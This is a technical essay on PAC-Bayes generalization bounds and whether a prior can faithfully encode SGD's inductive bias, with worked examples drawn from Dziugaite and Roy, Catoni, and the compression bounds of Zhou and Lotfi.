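# Can a PAC-Bayes Prior Faithfully Encode the Inductive Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent?

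## What does PAC-Bayes require of a prior, and what would it mean to encode SGD's bias?

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that put a ceiling on a trained model's error on new data. The ceiling depends on the model's error on the training data, the number of training examples, and how far training moved the model from a *prior*, a probability distribution over models, chosen before seeing the data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the ceiling holds with a stated probability and up to a stated margin. David McAllester proved early versions in the late 1990s.

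Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training neural networks. A large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and SGD's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions far more readily than others. Whether a PAC-Bayes prior can encode this bias also matters outside learning theory. People who argue that training would tend to produce an AI system with deceptive goals, or with aligned ones, are making a claim about which of many well-behaved models SGD would produce.

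### Many networks fit one training set

A training set is a list of examples, each an input with its correct label, such as an image of a handwritten digit and the digit it shows. The basic theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source and that new data will come from it too. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) distinguishes a model's average loss on the training set from its expected loss on a fresh draw. When the loss counts wrong labels, these are the training error and the true error. We can compute the training error but not the true error, because we don't know the source's distribution.

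A neural network turns an input into a label through layers of arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights. SGD starts from random weights. At each step, it takes a small batch of examples and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and it repeats these steps over many passes through the data. A random number generator sets the starting weights and the order of the batches, and a number called the seed sets the generator's initial state. With a different seed, SGD generally finishes at different weights, even with the same data and settings.

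Training data can leave a network a lot of freedom. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network on 55,000 images of digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The network had about 471,000 weights, more than eight per image. Its error was 0.1% on the training images and 1.8% on the test images. They then gave the images random labels and trained a network of the same design for 120 passes through the data instead of 20. This network reached a training error of 0.7% but did no better than chance on test images.

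In the random-label run, the network matched 55,000 arbitrary labels, so it could also match correct labels on half of the images and wrong labels on the other half. If the correctly labelled half is the training set, some setting of the weights fits it almost perfectly and gets nearly all the other images wrong. These weights have about the same training error as weights that generalize well. SGD on correct labels finds weights that do much better on the other images, and the data alone don't explain why.

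Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference among solutions that fit equally well, with no solution ruled out. His running example is a high-degree polynomial fitted to points that lie on a straight line. Infinitely many such curves pass through the points. If the designer adds a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, the fit is the straight line, but wigglier curves remain available for data that need them. The designer states this bias explicitly in the penalty, whereas SGD's bias arises from the architecture, the starting weights and the updates together. Researchers therefore have to infer it from the trained networks.

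### The prior, the posterior and the bound

Suppose we fix a single model before looking at any data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error exceeds its training error on n examples by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), which is about 0.005 for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). If we instead fix a list of M models and pick the best one after looking at the data, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ), because with more candidates there is more chance that one looks good by luck. Even a million candidates raise the margin only to 0.013. Alquier derives both results and presents PAC-Bayes as extending the argument to sets of models of any size, including infinite ones. PAC-Bayes replaces ln M with a distance between two probability distributions.

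A PAC-Bayes bound uses two distributions over models. The prior P must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound, while the posterior Q can be any distribution, chosen after seeing the data. The names come from Bayesian statistics, where a prior expresses someone's beliefs and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, but PAC-Bayes does not require Q to come from Bayes' rule. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) treats the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may or may not use, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) likewise requires only that the prior be independent of the sample.

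The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q||P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a code is built for P, giving shorter names to the models P makes more likely, KL(Q||P) is how much longer a message it needs, on average, to name a draw from Q than a code built for Q. When P spreads its probability evenly over M models and Q picks out one of them, the KL is exactly ln M, as in the simple case. Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, interprets the KL as the information gained in specialising from P to Q, which normally comes from the sample.

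McAllester's bound, with a logarithmic term that Maurer later sharpened, runs as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, for every Q at once,

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ].

The "error of Q" is the average error of a model drawn at random from Q. The number of examples n is in the denominator, so more data shrink the margin. The term ln(2√n/δ) accounts for the confidence level and stays small in practice. Because the bound holds "for every Q at once", a researcher may look at the data, try a thousand posteriors and keep whichever gives the lowest bound.

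### A worked example

With 50,000 examples, 95% confidence and a KL of 5,000 nats, the confidence term is ln(2√50,000 / 0.05), or about 9.1. Adding it to the KL gives 5,009.1, dividing by 100,000 gives 0.0501, and the square root is 0.224. The gap between training error and true error is therefore at most about 0.22, so a network that fits its training set perfectly has a true error of at most about 22%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% adds only about four nats and leaves 0.224 unchanged to three decimals. The bound depends almost entirely on the ratio of the KL to the number of examples.

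Make the KL ten times larger and the margin grows by a factor of √10, to 0.71. With two equally common classes a coin toss is wrong half the time, so a ceiling of 71% is worth nothing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, and one that guarantees more than is trivially true non-vacuous. In this example the line runs at about 25,000 nats, or half a nat per training example. (With ten equally common classes guessing fails 90% of the time, and even 71% would be a very weak guarantee.)

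The square-root bound is a simplification of a sharper one proved by Maurer, in which the KL term limits the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the training error as its mean and the other with the true error. When the training error is zero, the sharper form gives noticeably lower upper bounds on the true error, as these values for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence show.

| KL(Q\|\|P) in nats | Ceiling on true error, square-root form | Ceiling on true error, Maurer's form |
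|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 25,000 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 50,000 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Dziugaite and Roy report a real case close to the 5,000-nat example. They built a posterior around the weights of the digit network above, and its KL was 5,144 nats. The resulting error bound was 16.1%, while the posterior's measured test error was 3.4%. (The square-root form would give about 24% from the same numbers.) Five other architectures, the largest with 2.4 million weights, had bounds between 17% and just over 22%, so a fivefold increase in size raised the bound only slightly. On random labels the KL was 201,131 nats and the computed bound was 1.35, which is vacuous. Any valid bound would have been uninformative there, since it could not be below one half.

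### Why the prior must not see the data

The proof in Maurer's note starts with one model, fixed in advance, and the exponential of n times the divergence between the model's training error and its true error. Maurer shows that the average of this quantity over all possible training sets is at most 2√n (for n of 8 or more). The same limit holds after also averaging over models drawn from P, because the two averages can be taken in either order. This step requires independence: P must be the same distribution for every training set. Replacing draws from P with draws from Q then introduces the KL as a correction. Finally, a positive quantity whose average is at most 2√n can exceed 2√n/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

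If P may depend on the training set, the exchange of averages is no longer valid. P could then favour the models whose training error is misleadingly low on that set. Suppose a researcher trains the random-label network, then chooses a prior that puts all its probability on the network she has just found. Prior and posterior coincide, so the KL is zero and the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the error, although the true error is 50%.

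Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, describe the prior that copies the posterior as ideal but inadmissible. A prior P may not depend on the training sample, but *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) points out that it may depend on the distribution behind the sample. The prior may therefore use general knowledge about handwriting, but nothing that can be learned only from these 50,000 images. SGD's results averaged over every training set that the distribution could produce would be a legitimate prior, if anyone could compute it. Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on the network's random starting weights, which are set before any images are used in training. They chose the prior's width after seeing the data, from a list fixed in advance, which added a few nats to the bound's complexity term.

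### A valid bound needs no faithful prior

Independence is the only condition on P. The proof doesn't depend on how SGD works, so the bound holds even for a prior that describes SGD badly. Wilson notes that the prior need not have generated the true model, contain it, or play any part in training. If training behaves very differently from what the prior would suggest, the bound becomes loose but remains true. In Bayesian inference, by contrast, a bad prior can lead to a wrong conclusion.

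A valid bound is therefore not evidence that its prior resembles SGD. The prior in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution centered on its initial value, with the same variance for every weight. This choice makes the KL divergence easy to compute, and the 16.1% error bound holds whether or not trained networks are distributed that way.

A better description of SGD's bias can still help, and Aladrah and Anselmi tested one way to get it. Different weights often define the same function. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a·c behaves identically if a doubles and c halves. They show that the KL between distributions over weights equals the KL between the corresponding distributions over functions plus a nonnegative term, so part of the usual KL comes from differences that don't affect any prediction. They then built a prior, without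 using the data, that assigns probability to each function according to the geometry of the weights that produce it. In a regression task with weights of this product form, their prior cut the average KL by 40.69% compared with a neutral prior, and the PAC-Bayes bound by 21.40%. In a second test, on a component of attention layers, the gain was smaller and depended on the prior's scale. Both priors were valid throughout. The improvement suggests that the geometric prior captured some of SGD's bias in the regression task, but a lower KL is far from showing that the prior matches that bias.

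### Why a single network has infinite KL

Applying the bound to SGD's output meets a technical obstacle, because SGD returns a single network with fixed weights. A smooth prior over continuous weights gives any single point zero probability. A posterior that puts all its probability on one point therefore has a KL of ln(1/0), which is infinite. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) includes this case in its definition, setting the KL to infinity whenever the posterior Q gives positive probability to a set to which the prior P gives zero probability.

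Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, but this doesn't help much. With 32 bits for each of 471,000 weights and a prior that gives every bit pattern equal probability, the KL is about 10 million nats. The resulting upper bound on the error is close to 10, even though the error cannot exceed 1.

Authors therefore add noise to the weights. Dziugaite and Roy replaced each trained weight with a Gaussian and drew fresh weights for every prediction, which gives a posterior with a finite KL. Halving the width of a narrow Gaussian adds about 0.69 nats to the KL. Doing so for every weight in the network would add some 326,000 nats, more than sixty times their final KL of 5,144 nats. That final KL averages about 0.01 nats per weight, so the posterior must nearly coincide with the prior for most weights. This works only if the network tolerates a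 lot of noise. Their working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones.

Adding noise raised the training error from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the 16.1% error bound applies only to the noisy network. Dziugaite and Roy remark that extending the bound to a network without noise may require additional structure. Compressing the network into a short file also avoids the need for noise, since a prior can give every possible file a positive probability.

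### SGD's output distribution and the three demands

To compare a prior with SGD's bias, we need to express the bias as a distribution too. If we train repeatedly on the same training set with the same settings, varying only the random seed, we get a distribution over trained networks. This is SGD's output distribution on that training set. It is a valid PAC-Bayes posterior, and if we used it as Q, the bound would apply to the true error averaged over seeds.

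Nobody can evaluate that bound directly for a large network, because each training run yields only one draw from SGD's output distribution, and a handful of draws is far too few to estimate probabilities in 471,000 dimensions. In practice, people use a different posterior. Dziugaite and Roy started from a single run and tuned the centre and widths of their noise cloud to make the bound small, whereas SGD's output distribution covers the results of all the different seeds. Their 5,144 nats therefore measure how far the noise cloud is from the prior, not how far SGD's output distribution is from it.

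With the output distribution in hand, "encoding SGD's bias" splits into three separate demands on a prior: tightness, faithfulness and generality.

Tightness means that the KL is small compared with the number of examples, so that the bound is non-vacuous or better. Picard-Weibel (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, shows that this requires the prior to place enough probability on models with low true error, though that probability can be tiny. A posterior confined to a set of good models has a KL of at least ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the set. A KL of 5,000 nats, which is small enough for 50,000 examples, is therefore possible only if p is at least e^−5000, roughly 1 in 10^2171. Picard-Weibel also doubts that tightness explains why networks generalise, because why the prior favours good predictors still needs a separate explanation.

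A prior is faithful if, once restricted to the models that fit the data, it assigns them nearly the same probabilities as SGD does. Weights that define the same function make the same predictions, so for behaviour the comparison should be between the probabilities of functions.

A hypothetical example shows that a prior's faithfulness to SGD's bias is different from the tightness of its bound. Suppose only two networks, A and B, fit the training set, and SGD ends at A for 90% of seeds and at B for 10%. A prior that assigns the pair a total probability of e^−5000, split 90 to 10, is perfectly faithful. Its KL is 5,000 nats, which gives a margin of 0.224 with 50,000 examples. Reversing the split makes the prior wrong about which network SGD usually reaches, the only thing SGD's bias determines here, but the KL rises by only 1.8 nats and the margin is still 0.224. A third prior with the correct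 split but a total probability of e^−50,000 for the pair is also perfectly faithful, yet its margin is 0.71.

Generality requires one prior that is faithful on every learning problem, whatever the training set. This is difficult for a fixed distribution, because the ratio of the probabilities P gives to networks A and B is the same for every training set that both fit. With SGD, the ratio of the probabilities of reaching A and B can change with the training set, because the path SGD takes depends on the data.

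Candidates for such a prior include distributions based on description length, networks with random weights, part of the training data, or the training run itself. Each must meet all three requirements, as must any prior meant to express the claim that SGD favours deceptive goals, or aligned ones.

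## Which prior would match SGD exactly, and would a tight bound reveal it?

The *ideal prior* is SGD's output distribution averaged over all the training sets that the data source could produce. It has a lower expected KL than any other prior. Someone who knew the data source exactly and had unlimited computing time could estimate it by drawing many training sets, running SGD on each with many different seeds, and counting how often each network came out.

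### Deriving the ideal prior

Write Q_S for SGD's output distribution on a training set S, P* for the average of Q_S over training sets, and P for any prior. For every network h,

ln( Q_S(h) / P(h) ) = ln( Q_S(h) / P*(h) ) + ln( P*(h) / P(h) ),

because P*(h) cancels. Now average both sides, first over networks drawn from Q_S and then over training sets. The left side becomes the expected KL from the prior P. The last term doesn't mention S, and drawing a training set and then running SGD on it amounts to drawing a network from P*, so the last term becomes KL(P*||P). Hence

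average KL(Q_S||P) = average KL(Q_S||P*) + KL(P*||P).

Only the final term depends on P. It is zero when P equals P* and positive otherwise, so P* is the unique best choice. The other term on the right is the *mutual information* between the training set and the trained network, which measures how much knowing SGD's training set helps predict the network. No prior can make the expected KL smaller than this mutual information.

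Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, states this decomposition for posteriors in general. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* credits Langford and Blum with first asking, in 2003, which prior minimises the expected bound, and calls the answer the "oracle prior". This prior minimises the expected bound itself if the KL is a plain additive term in the bound. In McAllester's bound the KL is under a square root, so the oracle prior minimises only an upper limit on the expected bound.

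*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) notes that the ideal prior is valid because it depends on the data source and not on the sample. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) uses this prior, P*, to prove that an algorithm generalises well if its output carries few bits of information about its sample. The proof applies the PAC-Bayes theorem with the averaged output as the prior and the output on the actual sample as the posterior.

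Computing P* is another matter. Catoni calls it "only an ideal choice", since in every conceivable situation the data distribution is unknown. Even with a known distribution there would be a second obstacle, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of the weights that SGD learns, as *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* points out. (A training run does allow an estimate of the ideal prior's average code length, though not of the probabilities themselves.)

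### A learner with four possible outputs

A small example shows what the two terms measure. The learner has no random seed, so each training set leads to exactly one function. Over all training sets, it returns function 1 half the time, function 2 a quarter of the time, and functions 3 and 4 an eighth of the time each. The posterior for any one training set puts all its probability on a single function, so its KL is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the prior probability of that function. The table gives this KL under the ideal prior, a uniform prior, and a prior that assigns the ideal probabilities in reverse order.

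| Function | How often the learner returns it | Cost under the ideal prior | Cost under a uniform prior | Cost under the reversed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Average | | 1.75 bits | 2 bits | 2.625 bits |

The mutual information is 1.75 bits. The expected KL is 0.25 bits higher than this under the uniform prior and 0.875 bits higher under the reversed prior, and these differences equal KL(P*||P). In McAllester's bound, with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a KL of 1.75 bits gives a margin of 1.02%, and a KL of 2.625 bits gives 1.04%. Someone who saw only these two bounds would have little reason to suspect that one of the priors reverses the learner's preferences.

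Now suppose a second learner ignores its training set and picks one of the four functions at random, with the same probabilities. Its ideal prior is the same as before, but the expected KL is zero because the output doesn't depend on the training set. With the ideal prior, the expected KL therefore measures how strongly the output depends on the data, not how strong the learner's preferences are.

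### Where the ideal prior departs from the learner's bias

The ideal prior matches SGD's average output exactly. But faithfulness concerns the models that fit a particular training set, and the ideal prior can be wrong about those.

Suppose only two functions matter: a correct one, and a flawed one that errs on a rare kind of input. Half of all training sets contain an input of this kind. On these sets only the correct function fits, so the learner returns it. On the other half both functions fit, and the learner returns each with probability 1/2. A 50–50 prior is perfectly faithful to this learner because the learner favours neither function when both fit. But averaged over training sets, the learner returns the correct function 75% of the time and the flawed one 25%. The ideal prior matches this average, so it favours the correct function by three to one even when both fit.

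The ideal prior still has the lower expected KL, 0.31 bits against 0.5 bits for the 50–50 prior. Its advantage comes from the training sets that contain the rare input, because it already assigns 75% probability to the correct function. It thus combines the learner's bias with information about the data source. For a network trained to classify digits, the ideal prior would put most of its probability on networks that classify digits well, because SGD usually produces such networks from this source. Minimising the expected KL therefore favours a prior that reflects the data source as well as the learner's bias.

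The ideal prior does not guarantee a tight bound either. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* constructs a case with 100 training examples and a linear classifier that makes one pass through them. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and many that carry only noise. The learner adds each example to its weights with a step that shrinks over time, so the noise in the earliest examples strongly affects the final weights. A prior chosen without the data cannot account for that noise. The mutual information is so large that even the ideal prior yields an expected bound above 1, which is vacuous. The learner still has low error, since a bound that uses the first 24 examples to choose the prior and only the other 76 to measure the error is about 0.15.

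### Approximating it with the true error

Catoni calls the ideal prior unattainable and starts from a flat prior, which spreads probability broadly over the models. His posterior, the Gibbs posterior, multiplies each model's prior probability by exp(−λ × training error) and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger λ concentrates the probability on the models with the lowest training error. For a given prior, this posterior minimises Catoni's bound.

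The ideal prior for such a learner is the average of its Gibbs posteriors over training sets. Catoni guessed that a Gibbs distribution with the *true* error in the exponent would be close to this average, perhaps with a smaller constant β in place of λ, since averaging over training sets spreads the probability out. Nobody knows the true errors, but they tend to be close to the training errors, so the training data alone give an upper limit on the KL between the posterior and this prior. A researcher can therefore evaluate the bound without being able to write down the prior.

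With this method, the bound no longer includes the KL from the flat prior, but it multiplies the training error by a larger factor. When β is a tenth of the number of examples, the factor rises from about 1.05 to 1.25. Catoni concludes that the new bounds are better only in favourable circumstances, presumably when the sample is large relative to the complexity of the models.

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, sharpened the bounds in this framework, and Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*, later refined some of them and tuned both distributions from the observed sample. In 2013, Lever and his co-authors bounded the KL between the Gibbs posterior and its true-error counterpart by an expression that depends on λ and the number of examples but not on the data source. *Data-dependent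 PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* calls this remarkable but points out that, for a given λ, the bound is the same on every source, including those on which the posterior overfits badly, so it has to be loose on all of them. In that paper's experiments, weights sampled at high λ overfit data with random labels but not real data, and a bound that is the same in both cases cannot explain why they did not overfit the real data.

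These results are also weak evidence about SGD's bias because the Gibbs posterior weights two models with the same training error by the same factor, exp(−λ × training error). It therefore preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the flat prior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy relative of SGD, does approach a Gibbs distribution under some technical conditions. But if ordinary SGD favors one well-fitting network over another because of its path through the weights, a Gibbs posterior built on a flat prior will not capture that bias.

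### What the best guarantee depends on

Since the ideal prior is out of reach, one could instead test many priors and take a tight bound as a sign that a prior resembles SGD. A theorem by Picard-Weibel, Clerico, Moscoviz and Guedj limits what this could reveal. It applies to bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior. These include McAllester's, Maurer's and Catoni's bounds, but not those based on Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance of the losses into account. For bounds of this form, the best guarantee that any posterior can attain from a given prior depends only on how much probability the prior gives to models at each level of training error.

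Redistributing a posterior's probability among models with the same training error, in proportion to the prior, never makes the bound worse. Each group of such models keeps its total probability, so the average training error stays the same. The divergence from the prior falls or stays the same, because the new posterior differs from the prior only in how much probability it gives each group. The best posterior can therefore be found by looking only at error levels, regardless of the number of weights or the arrangement of the models.

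Their two-predictor example uses Catoni's bound, which for a constant λ (now a temperature, so that small values concentrate the posterior) reads

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + λ·KL(Q||P) + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

In an example with 500 data points, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the prior gives probability one half to each of two predictors, one that makes no errors on the data and one that is wrong half the time. The best posterior puts almost all its probability on the error-free predictor, at a KL of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The KL term then adds 0.007, the confidence term 0.030 and the last term 0.025, for a guarantee of 0.062. A second prior puts all its probability on a single predictor with a training error of 10%. The KL is then zero, but the guarantee is 0.100 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.155. The first prior gives a much better guarantee despite its higher average training error (25% against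 10%), because the posterior can concentrate on the prior's best models. The KL stays small as long as the prior gives those models enough probability in total.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that for Catoni's bound to guarantee an error of at most G with n examples, the prior must put a probability at least on the order of exp(−2G²n)/δ on models whose training error is not much above G. For a guarantee of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, this means at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on models with a training error below about 1.7%. A prior that contains no information about the task falls far short of this. A model that labels each of 60,000 digits at random has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of doing so well. Even if the prior already sorts the images into 20 pure clusters, and only the digit for each cluster is chosen at random, the probability is just 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰.

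The required probability falls quickly as the guarantee weakens, because G is squared in the exponent. By the same formula, a guarantee of 16% with 55,000 examples needs a probability of only about 10⁻¹²²⁰. Bounds tighter than Catoni's would also lower the requirement. For strong guarantees, though, there seems to be no natural data-free prior for deep networks that puts enough probability on good models. Researchers often fit the prior on part of the data instead, which usually gives a guarantee close to that from an ordinary test set.

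We can therefore learn something about a prior from a tight bound. If a prior gave each level of training error the same probability on real labels as on random ones, its best guarantee would be the same in both cases, and on random labels a valid guarantee usually can't beat guessing. A strong guarantee on real labels therefore shows that the prior gives more probability to models that fit the real labels well than to models that fit random labels equally well. The bound doesn't show how the prior divides that probability among the models that fit the real labels.

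### Swapping two models

The perfect predictor in the example can be split into two models, A and B, which both make no errors on the 500 data points. If the prior gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.1, and the bad predictor the remaining 0.5, models without errors still have half the probability in total, so the best guarantee is still 0.062. Swapping the probabilities of A and B changes the best posterior from four parts A and one part B to one part A and four parts B. The distribution of training error stays the same, however, so the guarantee does too.

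If SGD on this training set nearly always finds A, the first prior is a fair description of its bias and the second is a bad one, yet the best guarantee is the same for both. Even in a network with millions of weights, redistributing the prior's probability among models with equal training error doesn't change the best guarantee.

The swap doesn't make it easier to certify bad models. A researcher has to fix both priors before seeing the data, so she can't choose B because it fit. If B were wrong on half of all new inputs, its chance of classifying all 500 data points correctly would be 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. A model that has a substantial prior probability and fits the data is probably accurate on new data from the same source. The guarantee may therefore be justified for both A and B, but it doesn't show which one SGD is more likely to produce.

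### When the bound uses SGD's own output

The theorem is about the best posterior for each prior. The swap matters if we instead fix the posterior at SGD's output distribution. If SGD always returns A in the example, the KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats under the first prior and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats under the second. Catoni's bound is then 0.064 for the first and 0.078 for the second.

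The KL of SGD's own output contains a precise measure of faithfulness. Assume that SGD always fits the training set, and let F be the set of all models that fit it. Then

KL(Q_S||P) = ln( 1/P(F) ) + KL(Q_S||P restricted to F).

The first term measures how much fitting the data at all adds to the total, and it is the same however the prior divides its probability within F. The second is zero exactly when the restricted prior gives every model the same probability as SGD does. In the example, the terms are 0.69 and 0.22 nats for the first prior, and 0.69 and 1.61 nats for the swapped prior. The prior's faithfulness can be judged from the second term but not from the total alone, because a prior can also reduce the total by favouring models that tend to fit the data source, which lowers the first term, as the ideal prior did with the rare inputs. In a large network, the first term may also be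 thousands of nats, so much larger than the second that the total shows little about faithfulness.

Published bounds mostly use constructed posteriors instead, such as Dziugaite and Roy's noise cloud or the Gaussians in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, which are centred on the weights SGD learned in one run. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these posteriors either, since a Gaussian around one network cannot spread over every model with the same training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect their analysis to hold when the constructed posterior is nearly as good as the best one. When it is much worse, the bound may depend on how much probability the prior puts near the network SGD found. That would be some evidence about SGD's bias, but from only one run. Measuring faithfulness requires directly comparing, over many runs, how often SGD returns each function with how much probability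 the prior gives it.

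## Do description-length priors favour the networks that SGD finds?

To compare a prior with SGD's choices, we need a prior that gives each network a definite probability. A description-length prior does this by fixing a code in advance and halving a network's probability for each bit in its description. Networks with shorter descriptions are therefore more probable, in line with Occam's razor. If SGD also tends to find networks with short descriptions, such a prior might encode its bias.

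### From a code to a bound

A code gives each model its own string of bits. The code is *prefix-free* if no model's string is the beginning of another's, so a reader can always tell where a string ends. If we toss a fair coin to produce random bits and stop as soon as they spell out a model, a model with an L-bit string comes up with probability 2^−L. No sequence of tosses can spell out two models, since one string would then have to begin with the other, so the models' probabilities add up to at most one. If they add up to less, we can divide them by their sum to get a proper prior.

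The earlier bound for a list of M models gives each model an equal share δ/M of the permitted failure probability δ. A description-length prior divides δ unequally and gives a model with an L-bit code the share δ × 2^−L. The shares still add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bounds hold for all models at once, whichever one training picks. Putting this share in place of δ in the single-model bound gives

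true error ≤ training error + √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

The term L ln 2 is the code length in nats. It is also an upper limit on KL(Q||P) when the posterior Q puts all its probability on this model, so the bound applies to a single network without added noise.

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, an 8,000-bit description contributes 8,000 × 0.693 = 5,545 nats. Adding ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 and dividing by 100,000 gives 0.0555, and the square root of that is a gap of 0.24. An 800,000-bit description gives a gap of 2.4, which is vacuous. For two equally common classes and a network with no training errors, the bound is no better than guessing once the description reaches about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. Dziugaite and Roy's digit network is 1.9 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, so its description would have to shrink by a factor of more than 400 to get below that size.

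The description only has to specify what training chose. It can leave out the architecture, the decompression program and the random seed if the researcher fixed them before seeing the data. It does need slightly more bits than the file itself, because an ordinary computer file doesn't mark its own end. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, suggest spreading the prior evenly over all file lengths up to 2^72 bits, which adds 72 bits to every description.

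This prior is extreme as a model of SGD. If two functions fit the data equally well but one has a description 100 bytes longer, the prior makes that one 2^800 times less probable, a factor of roughly 10^241. Functions with long descriptions may still have substantial total probability, because there can be so many of them. But for the prior to be faithful, the relative probabilities with which SGD finds individual functions would have to follow this exponential rule.

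### The universal prior

A code can exploit only the regularities its designer thought of. The most general code lets any computer program that outputs the network and then stops serve as a description of it. The length of the shortest such program is the network's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, and the *universal prior* gives the network a probability proportional to 2^−K. If the weights were the digits of π, K would be low because a short program can print them, even though an ordinary file compressor would find no pattern.

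No algorithm can compute K in general. To show that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest that outputs a given network, we would have to show that no shorter program outputs it. Some shorter programs keep running, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop.

A bound doesn't need the exact value of K, however. Any program that outputs the network is at least as long as the shortest one, so using its length in place of K gives a valid but looser bound. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) use the universal prior this way in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They compress a network into a file, count its bits, and add a small number to mark where it ends (about 26 bits for an 8,000-bit file).

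Compressed size gives only an upper bound on K. A short file proves that a network is simple, but a failed attempt at compression doesn't prove that it is complex, because a shorter program might exist. To test whether SGD tends to find networks with low K, we would also need to know that the networks it rarely finds have high K, and no compressor can show that for an individual network.

### Compressing a trained network

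Zhou and colleagues used standard engineering tools to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a MobileNet, a network designed for devices with little computing power. They then pruned it, setting 67% of its weights to zero, and quantized the rest, rounding each weight to a value from a short list. This reduced the network from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. They also added Gaussian noise to the nonzero weights, which saved another 102 KiB because a network doesn't have to be described exactly when many nearby networks work equally well.

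The remaining 350 KiB come to about 1.7 nats per training image, for which the square-root formula gives a margin of 0.91. The network misclassified 35% of the training images, so adding the margin would have given a vacuous error bound above 100%. Zhou and colleagues instead used a form of Catoni's bound that is much tighter when the KL is large relative to the number of examples, and obtained an error bound of 96.5%. This is only just informative, since random guessing among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%. The pruned network's measured error on validation images was about 40%.

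Zhou and colleagues then asked whether networks that overfit are harder to compress. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random labels on a varying fraction of the images. The network always reached 100% training accuracy. Pruning half its weights barely reduced accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With further pruning, the networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if a learner tends to overfit, its outputs have high entropy, so no code can give them short descriptions on average.

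This is evidence that the networks SGD finds for real labels have shorter descriptions than those it finds for random labels. But SGD's bias is a preference among networks that fit the *same* labels. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the real-label network with other networks that fit the real labels, so it might be the most compressible of these or one of very many that are compressible enough.

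### Training inside a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues made the descriptions much shorter by changing the training. Ordinary training can move a network with 500,000 weights in 500,000 independent directions. They instead fixed the starting weights and a much smaller number of random directions, and let training choose only how far to move along each:

final weights = starting weights + P × w,

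where the columns of the matrix P are the random directions and w is the list of distances. Someone who has the random seed can regenerate the starting weights and P, so the description needs to contain only w.

They quantized w during training, adjusting both the distances and the list of allowed values. Arithmetic coding then uses fewer bits for the more frequent values. For example, if there were 1,000 distances, seven allowed values and an average of 2.5 bits per distance, the distances would take 2,500 bits. For each allowed value, their formula adds 16 bits for the value itself and 10 bits for its frequency. With another 2 bits of overhead, the total would be 2,684 bits. They chose the number of directions after seeing the results, and added a few bits to the description to account for this choice.

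| Data | Zhou and colleagues: size | Error bound | Lotfi and colleagues: size | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits, ten classes) | 6.23 KiB | 46% | 0.38 KB | 11.6% |
| ImageNet | 350 KiB | 96.5% | 46.3 KB | about 94% |

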